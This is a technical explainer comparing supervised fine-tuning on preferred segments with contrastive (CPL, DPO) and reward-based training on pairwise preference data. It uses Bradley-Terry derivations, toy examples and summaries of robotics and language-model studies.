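# Supervised fine-tuning on preferred behaviour compared with pairwise preference training

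## Preference data and three ways to train on them

Preference data are records of choices between two pieces of behaviour. An annotator, usually a person but sometimes another AI system, marks the better of two samples of what a robot or chatbot did. Developers collect these choices because, for many tasks, most people can tell a better attempt from a worse one even though nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. The crudest way to use them is to discard the rejected samples and train the model to copy the preferred ones. Other methods learn from both samples in each pair. They are more complicated and have failure modes of their own, and it isn't obvious in advance when they are worth the extra work.

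### What a comparison holds

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots. The contractors had a written rule for judging a robot called Hopper. The first priority was for the robot's centre to move to the right, and moving left was worse than not moving at all. If two clips were nearly tied, height was the tiebreaker. Suppose that in one clip Hopper's centre moves right as it falls over, while in the other Hopper stands upright and stays in place. Under the rule, the contractor should prefer the first clip.

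In a chatbot example, a user asks for the capital of Australia and the year it became the capital. The two responses are "Canberra, since 1901" and "Sydney, since 1901". Any annotator will pick the first, but the date is wrong in both (the federal parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927), and nothing in the pair marks it as wrong.

The dataset stores each judgment as a triple of two segments and a label. Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly between the segments when a contractor clicked "tie" and left the pair out if they clicked "can't tell". The triple doesn't record how much better the winner was, why the contractor chose it, or how good it was on its own.

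The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as Hopper's joint angles and speeds, or the conversation so far. An *action* is what the system does next, which is a set of motor commands for a robot and one token (a word or part of a word) for a language model. A *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. A *segment* is a short stretch of recorded behaviour, $\sigma = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_k, a_k)$, so a chatbot's response is a segment whose actions are tokens. The segment the annotator chooses from a pair is the *preferred segment* $\sigma^+$, and the other is the *rejected segment* $\sigma^-$.

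The policy that produced the recordings is called the *behaviour policy*. It may be a mixture, such as an early version of the robot's controller, a later version and a human operator. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the policy kept acting while the contractors judged, so it kept producing new clips. By contrast, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes the standard *offline* setting, in which the learner has a fixed set of trajectories from one or several behaviour policies, preference labels on pairs of segments from some of those trajectories, and no further contact with the environment.

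### A preferred segment is not a demonstration

A demonstration is behaviour that somebody offers as a model to copy, such as a surgeon guiding a robot arm through a suture or an expert writing the answer she would like the chatbot to give. Many imitation algorithms assume that demonstrations are optimal, or optimal apart from some noise. A preferred segment was only judged better than one alternative, so it may not be worth copying. For example, a segment in which Hopper fell was preferred to one in which it stood still.

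Being preferred is only a weak endorsement of a segment. If the annotator never errs and both segments come at random from the same behaviour policy, the winner sits, on average, at the 67th percentile of that policy's output. One winner in four is still below the median, because in a quarter of the pairs both segments are. These percentiles are relative to the behaviour policy, so if that policy never reached the goal, none of the preferred segments did either.

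Comparisons have a great advantage over demonstrations because people can give them for tasks they cannot perform. Nobody can demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and no resemblance to a human one, but Christiano and colleagues found that contractors could compare two clips of such a body moving in three to five seconds on average. So developers often have plenty of comparisons and no demonstrations, and are tempted to treat the comparisons as demonstrations.

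### From scores to choices

Annotators are inconsistent, so the standard model of their choices is probabilistic. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each segment a score $S(\sigma)$ and sets

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{S(\sigma^1)}}{e^{S(\sigma^1)} + e^{S(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(\sigma^1) - S(\sigma^2))}}$$

where $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means that the annotator prefers the first segment. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95 however lopsided the pair.

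Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, or equivalently to minimize the sum of $-\log P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-)$ over the dataset. Each probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. The data can therefore be used to rank one segment above another, but not to determine whether either is good.

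The formula leaves open what the score is. Most work on preference learning uses the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected within the segment:

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$$

On this view, an annotator adds up the good and bad things that happen in each clip and tends to choose the clip with the larger total. In *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) give a simple counterexample. Suppose the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and two clips both miss the goal. Both have a partial return of 0, so the model predicts that annotators are equally likely to choose either one. But if one robot was heading for the goal and the other away from it, almost everyone would prefer the first.

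The alternative is to score decisions. Write $V^*(s)$ for the return one can expect from state $s$ by acting optimally from then on, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the return from taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. The *advantage* $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The second score is its sum,

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

and the negative of that sum is the segment's *regret*. (Hejna and colleagues also discount later steps in both scores.) If the environment has no randomness and no discounting, the intermediate values cancel and the summed advantage becomes

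$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

which is the partial return plus a correction for how much better or worse off the robot is at the end of the clip.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, illustrate the correction with a pair of two-step segments. Each step has a reward of −1, so both segments have a partial return of −2, but one has a regret of 0 and the other a regret of 4. These numbers fit a start five steps from the goal, where $V^*$ is −5. Moving two steps towards the goal leaves three to go, for a total return of −5 and a regret of 0. Moving two steps away leaves seven to go, for a total return of −9 and a regret of 4. The probability of choosing the zero-regret segment is 0.5 under partial return and 0.98 under regret.

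In the sparse-goal case, where the only reward is at the goal, a detour loses nothing if there is no step cost or discount and the robot can still get there, so regret cannot separate the two segments either. Adding a discount fixes this. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, two steps towards a goal five steps away have a summed advantage of 0, and two steps in the opposite direction have about −0.20.

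### Which score fits human choices

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the regret score and tested it on people. Their task was a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, coins added 1, and roadblocks took away 1. Subjects learned these values as dollar amounts, drove the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects remained.

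Because the true rewards were known, the researchers could compute both scores for every segment and compare how well each predicted the choices. They measured this by the average of $-\log P$ on held-out choices, where lower is better. A coin flip gets 0.69, partial return got 0.62 and regret got 0.57. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the choice a person actually made. Regret was the better predictor, but neither score predicts individual choices very well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects still leaned towards the segment that ended in a better position relative to where it began, which also supports regret.

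The gap mattered most when data were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences per training set, rewards fitted under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under partial return. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. The comparison favours partial return more than it appears to, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help it. Without that batch, partial return did worse than a random policy.

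One game with no randomness, played by people who had just learned the rewards, is limited evidence. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of game and again found that subjects with no special instruction gave preferences closer to regret than to partial return. They also found that asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers towards partial return, though the effect was small and each group had only nine subjects. This is relevant to older datasets because the contractors who judged Hopper were told to consider only the events they saw in the clip, which is close to telling them to use partial return.

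One objection to regret as a model of human preferences is that it assumes annotators can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues themselves liken this to the assumption in imitation learning that demonstrations are near-optimal. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, doubt that annotators know the optimal policy, and instead add to the clip's rewards an estimate of the rewards that the policy shown would go on to collect. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, worry about mistaken beliefs. If an annotator wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, she will approve of a move to the left, and a learner that treats her choice as a judgement about optimal play will infer that there is something valuable on the left. Marklund and Van Roy add the annotator's own estimate of future return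 to the partial return, which separates what she wants from what she believes.

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, raise a different problem, which particularly affects offline data. The summed advantage is calculated as if optimal play would follow every segment, but a segment from a poor behaviour policy was actually followed by poor play. They argue that a proper measure of regret has to account for which policy produced each segment, a label that offline datasets often lack.

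In all these alternatives, annotators look past the end of the clip, which seems right for robots. For chatbots, the dispute mostly disappears. Two complete responses to one prompt start from the same state, and tokens are appended deterministically. If the exchange ends there, $V^*$ is the same at the start of both responses and zero at the end of both, so the corrections cancel and the two scores give identical probabilities. The scores are no longer equivalent if the conversation continues, because a response can be pleasant in itself and still leave the user in a worse position for the next question.

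### Three routes from pairs to a policy

*Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on preferred segments* keeps only $\sigma^+$ from each pair and trains the policy to give the actions in that segment high probability. A *contrastive preference loss*, such as CPL or the language-model method DPO (direct preference optimisation), uses both segments. It trains the policy so that its log-probabilities, put in place of the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, predict the annotator's choice. A *reward-based method* also uses both segments, but to fit a reward function. This function can then label all the unlabelled recordings as well, before a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on them.

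On the Hopper pair, the first route raises the probability of the motor commands that led to the fall. A contrastive loss raises their probability relative to the commands that kept the robot upright. The reward-based route fits a reward that scores rightward movement above standing still, and whether the robot keeps falling depends on the other pairs and recordings.

The imitation route is the oldest of the three. It comes from behaviour cloning, which treats control as ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the recorded action as the correct output. The usual early example is ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained in the late 1980s to steer a van from examples of correct steering. Cloning copies bad actions as well as good ones, so researchers with mixed recordings began filtering them first, for instance by keeping only the 10% of trajectories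 with the highest return. Language-model developers similarly sampled many responses, had people rate them, and fine-tuned the model on those with the top ratings. Both filters use an absolute grade and can be as strict as the developer likes. SFT on preferred segments uses only the comparison, and it keeps one segment from every pair, even when both are bad.

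## What imitating only the preferred segments learns

SFT on preferred segments minimises the negative log-likelihood of the actions in the winning segments,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^+,\sigma^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset of pairs. A recorded action that has probability 0.5 under the policy adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that has probability 0.05 adds 3.0. The gradient is

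$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^+,\sigma^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+)\Big]$$

and training steps in the opposite direction, pushing up the log-probability of every action in every winner. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a language model for mathematics, puts several training methods into a common form, in which a coefficient multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. For SFT the coefficient is always 1. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), gives the coefficients for fine-tuning on sampled answers that pass a correctness check, which are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. SFT on preferred segments applies the same rule to winners and losers. A segment that won by a hair counts as much as one that won easily. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026)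 describes this constant weight as giving every recorded answer the same, maximal advantage.

The rejected segment $\sigma^-$ does not appear inside the brackets of either formula, so if a developer keeps the preferred segments and replaces every rejected one, the gradient stays the same. In the chatbot example, the update towards "Canberra, since 1901" is identical whether the losing response was "Sydney, since 1901", a string of random characters, or the fully correct "Canberra, since 1927" that a careless annotator passed over. A comparison affects the policy only by deciding which of the two segments stays in the training set, so the improvement depends on how much better the winners are than the recordings as a whole.

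### The factor-of-two limit

The following derivation, which is not an experimental result, gives an exact answer for the simplest case. It assumes a single state, pairs whose two actions are drawn independently from the behaviour policy $\mu$, unlimited data, and a policy that can represent any set of probabilities. $P(a \succ b)$ is the probability that the annotator prefers action $a$ to action $b$, with $P(a \succ a) = 1/2$.

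An action can win as the first draw or as the second. The chance that $a$ comes up first and wins is $\mu(a) \sum_b \mu(b) P(a \succ b)$, and the chance that it comes up second and wins is the same. Negative log-likelihood is lowest when the policy's probabilities equal the shares in the training data, so SFT converges to

$$\pi(a) = 2\,\mu(a) \sum_b \mu(b)\, P(a \succ b)$$

The sum is the average probability that $a$ beats another draw from $\mu$. It cannot exceed 1, so no action's probability can more than double.

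Suppose the behaviour policy takes a good action 10% of the time and a bad one the rest of the time. With perfect labels, the good action always beats the bad one and ties with itself, which counts as half a win, so its average win rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. The trained policy then takes the good action 2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 19% of the time. This equals the probability that at least one of the two draws is good, 1 − 0.9². If the labels instead follow the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 2, the good action beats the bad one with probability 0.88, and the trained policy takes it about 17% of the time.

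More data doesn't help, because even with infinitely many pairs the policy learns to take the good action only 19% of the time. The annotator picks the good action whenever a pair contains one, but 81% of the pairs contain two bad actions, and each of those pairs adds a bad action to the training set. Training with a contrastive loss on the same perfect labels doesn't have this limit.

The factor of two arises because choosing one segment from each pair keeps half the data. A filter that keeps a fraction $f$ of the recordings can multiply any action's share by at most $1/f$. Keeping the top 10% could multiply a share by ten, and in the example it would leave only good actions. Results for the simulated Hopper are consistent with this. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, list scores on a standard set of recordings from Hopper's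 training, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. Cloning all the recordings scored 18.1, and cloning the 10% with the highest return scored 75.9. But pairwise labels don't directly supply the grades that such a strict filter needs.

Repeating the process is a second way around the limit. Collecting fresh pairs from the 19% policy and training again raises the good action's share to 34%, and further rounds raise it to 57% and 81%. This isn't possible in offline training, where the developer can't collect new recordings. Labelling more pairs from the same recordings isn't enough either. If an annotator compared every recording with every other and SFT counted each win once, the best recording would get about twice the average weight, the median recording would get the average weight, and the worst would get none.

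When there is more than one state, the limit still holds for whole segments that begin in the same state, but the probability of a single action within a segment can rise by much more. Suppose a robot grabs a rail in one of every ten stumbles. If the segments where it grabs the rail win their comparisons and the ones where it stumbles without grabbing lose, every winning segment with a stumble also has a grab, so SFT teaches the robot to grab the rail every time it stumbles. Selection works well on actions that decide comparisons by themselves, but most actions in a long segment don't decide them.

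### How long segments dilute the signal

Suppose that half of all recorded actions are good, that each action in a segment is good or bad independently of the others, and that the annotator always picks the segment with more good actions, choosing at random when the counts are equal. These are again assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic tractable. For segments of length $k$, the share of good actions among the winners is

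$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\binom{2k}{k}\frac{1}{4^k} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi k}}$$

where $\pi$ in the approximation is the number 3.14. (The excess over one half is half the expected difference between the two counts, divided by the length.)

| Segment length | Good actions in an average recording | Good actions in an average winner | Share of good actions among winners |
|---|---|---|---|
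| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 64% |
| 16 | 8 | 9.1 | 57% |
| 64 | 32 | 34.3 | 53.5% |

Making segments four times as long roughly halves the improvement. At length 64, the length Hejna and colleagues used for simulated robot arms, the average winner has only about two more good actions than the average recording. It also has about 30 bad actions, which SFT copies with the same coefficient of 1 as the good ones. The annotator was right every time in this example, but one choice between two segments carries at most one bit of information, which SFT spreads over 64 actions.

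The same thing happens on a small scale with the response "Canberra, since 1901". It was preferred for its first word, but SFT also raises the probability of the wrong date.

Real recordings can be better or worse than this for imitation. The assumption that actions are good or bad independently is pessimistic when the data come from a mixture of controllers, because a good controller tends to produce segments that are good throughout. If every segment is entirely good or entirely bad, good actions make up 75% of the winners' actions at any segment length. At the other extreme, the annotator's choice depends on a single step, such as whether a gripper closes on a handle. Good actions then make up 75% of the winners' actions at that step and 50% at the other 63. The policy improves at the step that matters and keeps imitating the behaviour policy everywhere else. That may be acceptable if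 the other steps are harmless, but it is a problem if they include mistakes that the annotator overlooked because both segments contained them.

### What happens to rejected behaviour

Since the loss has no term for rejected segments, their probability can only change as a side effect of training on the preferred ones. One side effect is normalisation. Probabilities in a state must sum to 1, so raising one action lowers the others. In a policy that computes its probabilities from one adjustable score, or *logit*, per action, the update on a recorded action $a$ changes the logit of each action $b$ in proportion to

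$$\mathbb{1}[a = b] - \pi(b)$$

where the first term is 1 for the recorded action and 0 for the rest. Take three actions. One is preferred and has probability 0.5, one is rejected and has 0.25, and one has never appeared in any pair and also has 0.25. A single step with a learning rate of 1 moves the preferred action to 0.68 and both of the others to 0.16. The rejected action loses probability only because it isn't the preferred one, and an action that no annotator has ever seen loses exactly as much.

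The other side effect is generalisation, and it can work in the opposite direction. A neural network has no separate logit for each response. It computes all of them from shared parameters, so training on one response also moves the logits of responses that resemble it. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren breaks the effect of one training example on another prediction into three factors. For a small learning rate $\eta$, training on output $y$ in context $x$ changes the log-probabilities in context $x'$ by approximately

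$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

The prediction gap $\mathcal{G}$ is the difference between the model's current probabilities and the recorded output, and it sets the direction and size of the update. The similarity $\mathcal{K}$ measures how far a parameter change made for $x$ also moves the logits for $x'$. The normalisation $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting the average change from each. The formula applies directly to a single token, and a full response needs more bookkeeping. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same formula to study how training on one prompt changes the answers to others in chatbots that refuse too many requests.

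A rejected response gains probability when similarity raises it more than normalisation lowers it. In an invented example, a model never trained for dialogue gives probability 0.1 to a preferred reply, 0.1 to a rejected reply and 0.8 to text that isn't a reply. The two replies share a parameter for "sounds like an assistant", and each of the three options also has its own parameter. One step of SFT on the preferred reply, again with a learning rate of 1, raises the preferred reply to 0.49 and the rejected one to 0.18, with both gains coming from the text that isn't a reply. On a second step the rejected reply falls to 0.13, because the model has already learned most of what the replies have in common and normalisation now has the larger effect. Training on a large dataset with few repeats may never reach this later phase for any particular prompt.

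In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta, on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons between chatbot replies. In each batch, they also measured the log-probability of the rejected responses, which the model wasn't trained on. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the chosen ones.

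Hong and colleagues say the probability of rejected responses rose because the SFT loss doesn't penalise them. This explains why nothing stopped the rise, but it can't be the whole explanation, since normalisation alone would have made rejected responses less probable. The rise more likely happened because the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are very similar. They share a topic, format and tone, and often whole sentences.

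It's also unclear how bad the result is. One would expect the effect to be largest in a small model that hasn't been tuned for dialogue, because almost any reply is more like the training data than what the model produced before. Some of the rise therefore comes from the model learning to write replies, which the developer wants. It is more worrying that the two curves stayed close together. If the model had learned the annotators' preferences well, the chosen responses should have become clearly more likely than the rejected ones. The experiment shows that SFT on chosen responses can make rejected ones more likely, but it covers only one small model and one dataset, so it doesn't show how often this happens or whether it persists in larger models.

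### The case for imitation

The limit on how much this method can improve the policy also limits how much damage it can do. An action that never appears in the recordings has $\mu(a) = 0$ and stays at 0, and a bad action can't become more than twice as common however badly the annotator errs. If the labels are pure noise, every action beats a random rival half the time and the optimum is the behaviour policy. If better actions win more often, as they do under the Bradley-Terry model, the formula shifts probability towards them and the average score goes up. So in the single-state case, SFT on preferred segments never makes the policy worse on average than the behaviour policy unless the annotators tend to prefer worse actions. Neither of the other two routes from pairs to a policy offers such a simple guarantee, though this one applies only to the optimum and doesn't cover errors that compound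 when an imperfect copy acts on its own.

The target is also stable, because the average gradient is zero once the policy's probabilities match the frequencies in the preferred segments. A large network can still memorise a small dataset, but developers can detect this with held-out data. They need only one model in memory, with no reward model or reference policy, and can reuse the pretraining code.

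SFT also combines well with ordinary cloning. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which studied learning the video game StarCraft II from recorded games, found that filtering for better games improved the examples but left fewer of them, which hurt generalisation. Cloning all the games first and then fine-tuning on top-tier games generalised better than training on either set alone. Hejna and colleagues built the SFT baseline in their robot experiments the same way, cloning all segments first and then only the preferred ones. The rejected segments do affect this version, though oddly, because the policy begins by imitating them too.

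### Imitation as a lower bound on reinforcement learning

There is also a theoretical argument that imitating good recordings is a conservative form of reinforcement learning. Qin and Springenberg begin with recordings that either succeed or fail. The reinforcement-learning objective $J(\pi)$ is the probability that a segment from the new policy succeeds. To estimate it from recordings of $\mu$, one reweights each recording by how much more likely it is under the new policy:

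$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(\sigma)}{\mu(\sigma)}\,R(\sigma)\right]$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\pi(\sigma)$ is the probability that the policy produces the whole segment. For any positive number $x$, it is true that $x \geq 1 + \log x$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\pi) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim\mu}\left[\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi(\sigma)}{\mu(\sigma)}\right)R(\sigma)\right] = c\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\in\mathcal{D}^+}\big[\log\pi(\sigma)\big] + \text{constant}$$

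where $\mathcal{D}^+$ is the set of successful recordings and $c$ is the fraction that succeeded. The right-hand side is the SFT objective, apart from constants. Raising the likelihood of successful recordings therefore raises a floor under the success rate. The inequality is exact when the two policies are the same and becomes looser as they move apart.

The argument also applies to pairs if success means winning a comparison against a random recording from $\mu$. Then $J(\pi)$ is the probability that the new policy beats the behaviour policy, and $c$ is 1/2. In the example with a 10% good action and perfect labels, the bound quickly stops being useful.

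| How often the policy takes the good action | Probability of beating the behaviour policy | Lower bound that SFT maximises |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the behaviour policy) | 50% | 0.50 |
| 19% (the SFT optimum) | 54.5% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.18 |

The true win rate keeps rising, but the bound peaks at 19% and then falls. The logarithm heavily penalises a policy that stops taking actions that are common among the winners, and most of the winners here are bad actions that beat other bad actions. So the bound justifies a modest step away from the behaviour policy, but it gives very little information about how good the resulting policy is compared with the best one available.

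Qin and Springenberg illustrate the gap with a choice between two levers. The right lever always succeeds and the left one succeeds half the time. The recordings contain equal numbers of pulls on each lever. Two thirds of the successful pulls are on the right, so SFT on those pulls chooses the right lever two thirds of the time and succeeds with probability 5/6, although always pulling right would never fail. Imitating the winners of pairwise comparisons does slightly worse. If an annotator compares random pairs of pulls by whether they succeeded and breaks ties at random, 62.5% of the winners are pulls on the right.

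The proposed remedy, importance-weighted SFT, gives more weight to successful recordings that are more likely under the improving policy than under the policy that produced them. In the lever example, the policy learns to pull right every time. The method needs no failed recordings because it uses how often the original policy pulled each lever. If half the recorded pulls were on the left but only a third of the successes were, the left lever must have failed more often. In preference data, the rejected segments could supply this information if a model were trained to imitate both segments of every pair.

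The evidence that the weighting helps is mixed. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with it on 1,000 curated examples of mathematical reasoning scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same examples, a difference of three questions out of 30. On MATH500, a larger set of easier problems, the scores were 94.8% and 94.4%. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a rival weighting, found an average gain from 30.28 to 31.86 across five mathematics benchmarks in an offline setting. It also found some cases in which the importance-weighted version did worse than plain SFT.

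The rival weighting is motivated by another way to write the same gradient. *GFT* (2026) shows that SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples with a sparse reward. A sample is rewarded only if it matches the recorded response, and the reward is inversely proportional to that response's probability under the policy. Unlikely responses in the data therefore have the strongest influence on training. *On the Generalization of SFT* counteracts this by using the model's own token probabilities as weights, and reports improvements on nearly all its datasets. However, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that this method improved performance on some reasoning tasks but was unstable on others. Plain SFT performs somewhat worse, but one advantage is that it has no such weights to control.

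### Imitation as learning a reward

A second theoretical account treats SFT as a way of discovering a reward. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, start from the aim of matching an expert's distribution of states and actions while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They turn this into a search over reward functions, in which each candidate reward has a best policy. For a language model, the reward and its best policy satisfy

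$$\frac{r(x,y) + V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_0)}{\beta} = \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response so far, $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference policy, and $V^*(s_0)$ and $V^*(s_t)$ are the values of the starting state and the current one. If one measures the mismatch with the expert by total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences between two distributions), substituting this formula into the search leaves the ordinary SFT objective plus terms that the derivation treats as constants. DPO uses the same link between reward and policy, so Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT and DPO both learn implicit rewards of the same form.

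This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference is optimal for some reward of this form. Having an implicit reward therefore doesn't distinguish a good training method from a bad one. The derivation also simplifies the initial values, and the algebra behind the choice of total variation holds only for rewards within a bounded range, which maximum likelihood doesn't enforce. I don't think either point makes the account useless, but the step from expert demonstrations to preferred segments matters more here. After that step, the implicit reward measures only how much more common a response is among the preferred segments than under the reference policy.

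In this account, the reference policy enters the SFT objective only as a constant, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. SFT therefore keeps the policy near the data, but not necessarily near the model that the developer started with. If the responses came from other models, SFT can overwrite abilities that the starting model already had, a less serious concern when the starting model produced them itself. Wang and colleagues suggest a smaller learning rate as a crude substitute for the missing constraint, and report win rates up to six percentage points higher in tests of instruction following. They trained their models on ordinary demonstrations in the SFT stage and then applied DPO, so the result supports a smaller learning rate in that pipeline but is only indirect evidence about SFT on preferred responses.

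In the 10% example, the implicit-reward formula shows that SFT retains only part of the annotator's judgement. The behaviour policy is the reference, and $\beta = 1$. With Bradley-Terry labels and a true reward gap of 2, SFT moves the good action from 10% to about 17% and the bad one from 90% to about 83%. The implicit reward of each action is the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, which gives about 0.52 for the good action and −0.08 for the bad one. These rewards rank the actions correctly, but the gap between them is 0.60 instead of 2.

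## Contrastive losses: learning from both members of the pair

In the 10% example, SFT kept only 0.60 of the annotators' gap of 2 because it models which actions appear among the winners. A contrastive preference loss instead models the choice between the two segments, using the policy's log-probabilities as scores. The derivation of CPL gives conditions under which a log-probability can measure how good an action is.

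### From regret to log-probability

Hejna and colleagues start from the regret model of preferences, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks the weight of later steps:

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t^+, a_t^+) - \sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t^-, a_t^-)\Big)$$

where $\text{logistic}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. One could train a network to output $A^*$ and then extract a policy from it. The trouble is that not every function is the optimal advantage function of some task. A valid one has to satisfy a constraint in every state, which is very hard to enforce in a large network with continuous actions.

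Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning offers a way round this. It adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where the temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. From here on, $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$ refer to this objective, so they include the bonuses. In each state, the optimal policy chooses its probabilities to maximise

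$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big[Q^*(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities summing to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q^*(s,b)/\alpha}}$$

Putting this policy back into the sum gives its maximum, $V^*(s) = \alpha \log \sum_b e^{Q^*(s,b)/\alpha}$. The denominator is therefore $e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}$, and taking logarithms yields the identity that CPL depends on:

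$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

For example, suppose a single state has a good action worth 2 and a bad action worth 0, with $\alpha = 1$. Then $V^* = \log(e^2 + 1) = 2.13$, so the advantages are −0.13 and −2.13. Their exponentials, 0.88 and 0.12, are the optimal policy's probabilities. Even the better action has a slightly negative advantage, because the optimal policy sometimes takes the other one. As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the best action's advantage approaches zero, which is its value under the ordinary definition.

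Replacing $A^*$ with $\alpha \log \pi_\theta$ in the preference model, and taking the negative log-likelihood of the annotators' choices, gives the CPL loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^+,\sigma^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \text{logistic}\Big(\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\Big)\right]$$

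This is logistic regression on the difference between two discounted sums of log-probabilities. Training needs no reward model, value function or new behaviour from the policy. The constraint that $e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}$ must sum to 1 over the actions in each state always holds, because a policy's probabilities sum to 1.

### When CPL recovers the optimal policy

Hejna and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that CPL recovers the optimal policy $\pi^*$ given unlimited preferences from annotators whose choices, including their noise, follow the regret model. The proof also assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities and that the comparisons cover all possible segments.

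The reasoning is easiest to follow with two segments that are identical until the last state and then take different actions, $a$ and $b$. Everything before the last action cancels. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of each choice equals the true one, which forces

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(b \mid s)} = A^*(s,a) - A^*(s,b)$$

So the comparisons determine the ratio between the probabilities of any two actions in a state. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the ratios determine the whole policy. (The published proof takes a different route, summing over the last action of each segment. That step works as written only without discounting, but the argument above holds with a discount too.)

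Knox and colleagues proved that regret preferences are enough to identify optimal behaviour whether or not annotators make mistakes. CPL's theorem, however, requires some mistakes, because their frequency is the only evidence of how far apart two actions are. If annotators choose the good action over the bad one 88% of the time, the gap is 2, but if they always choose it, the gap could be 10 or 1,000.

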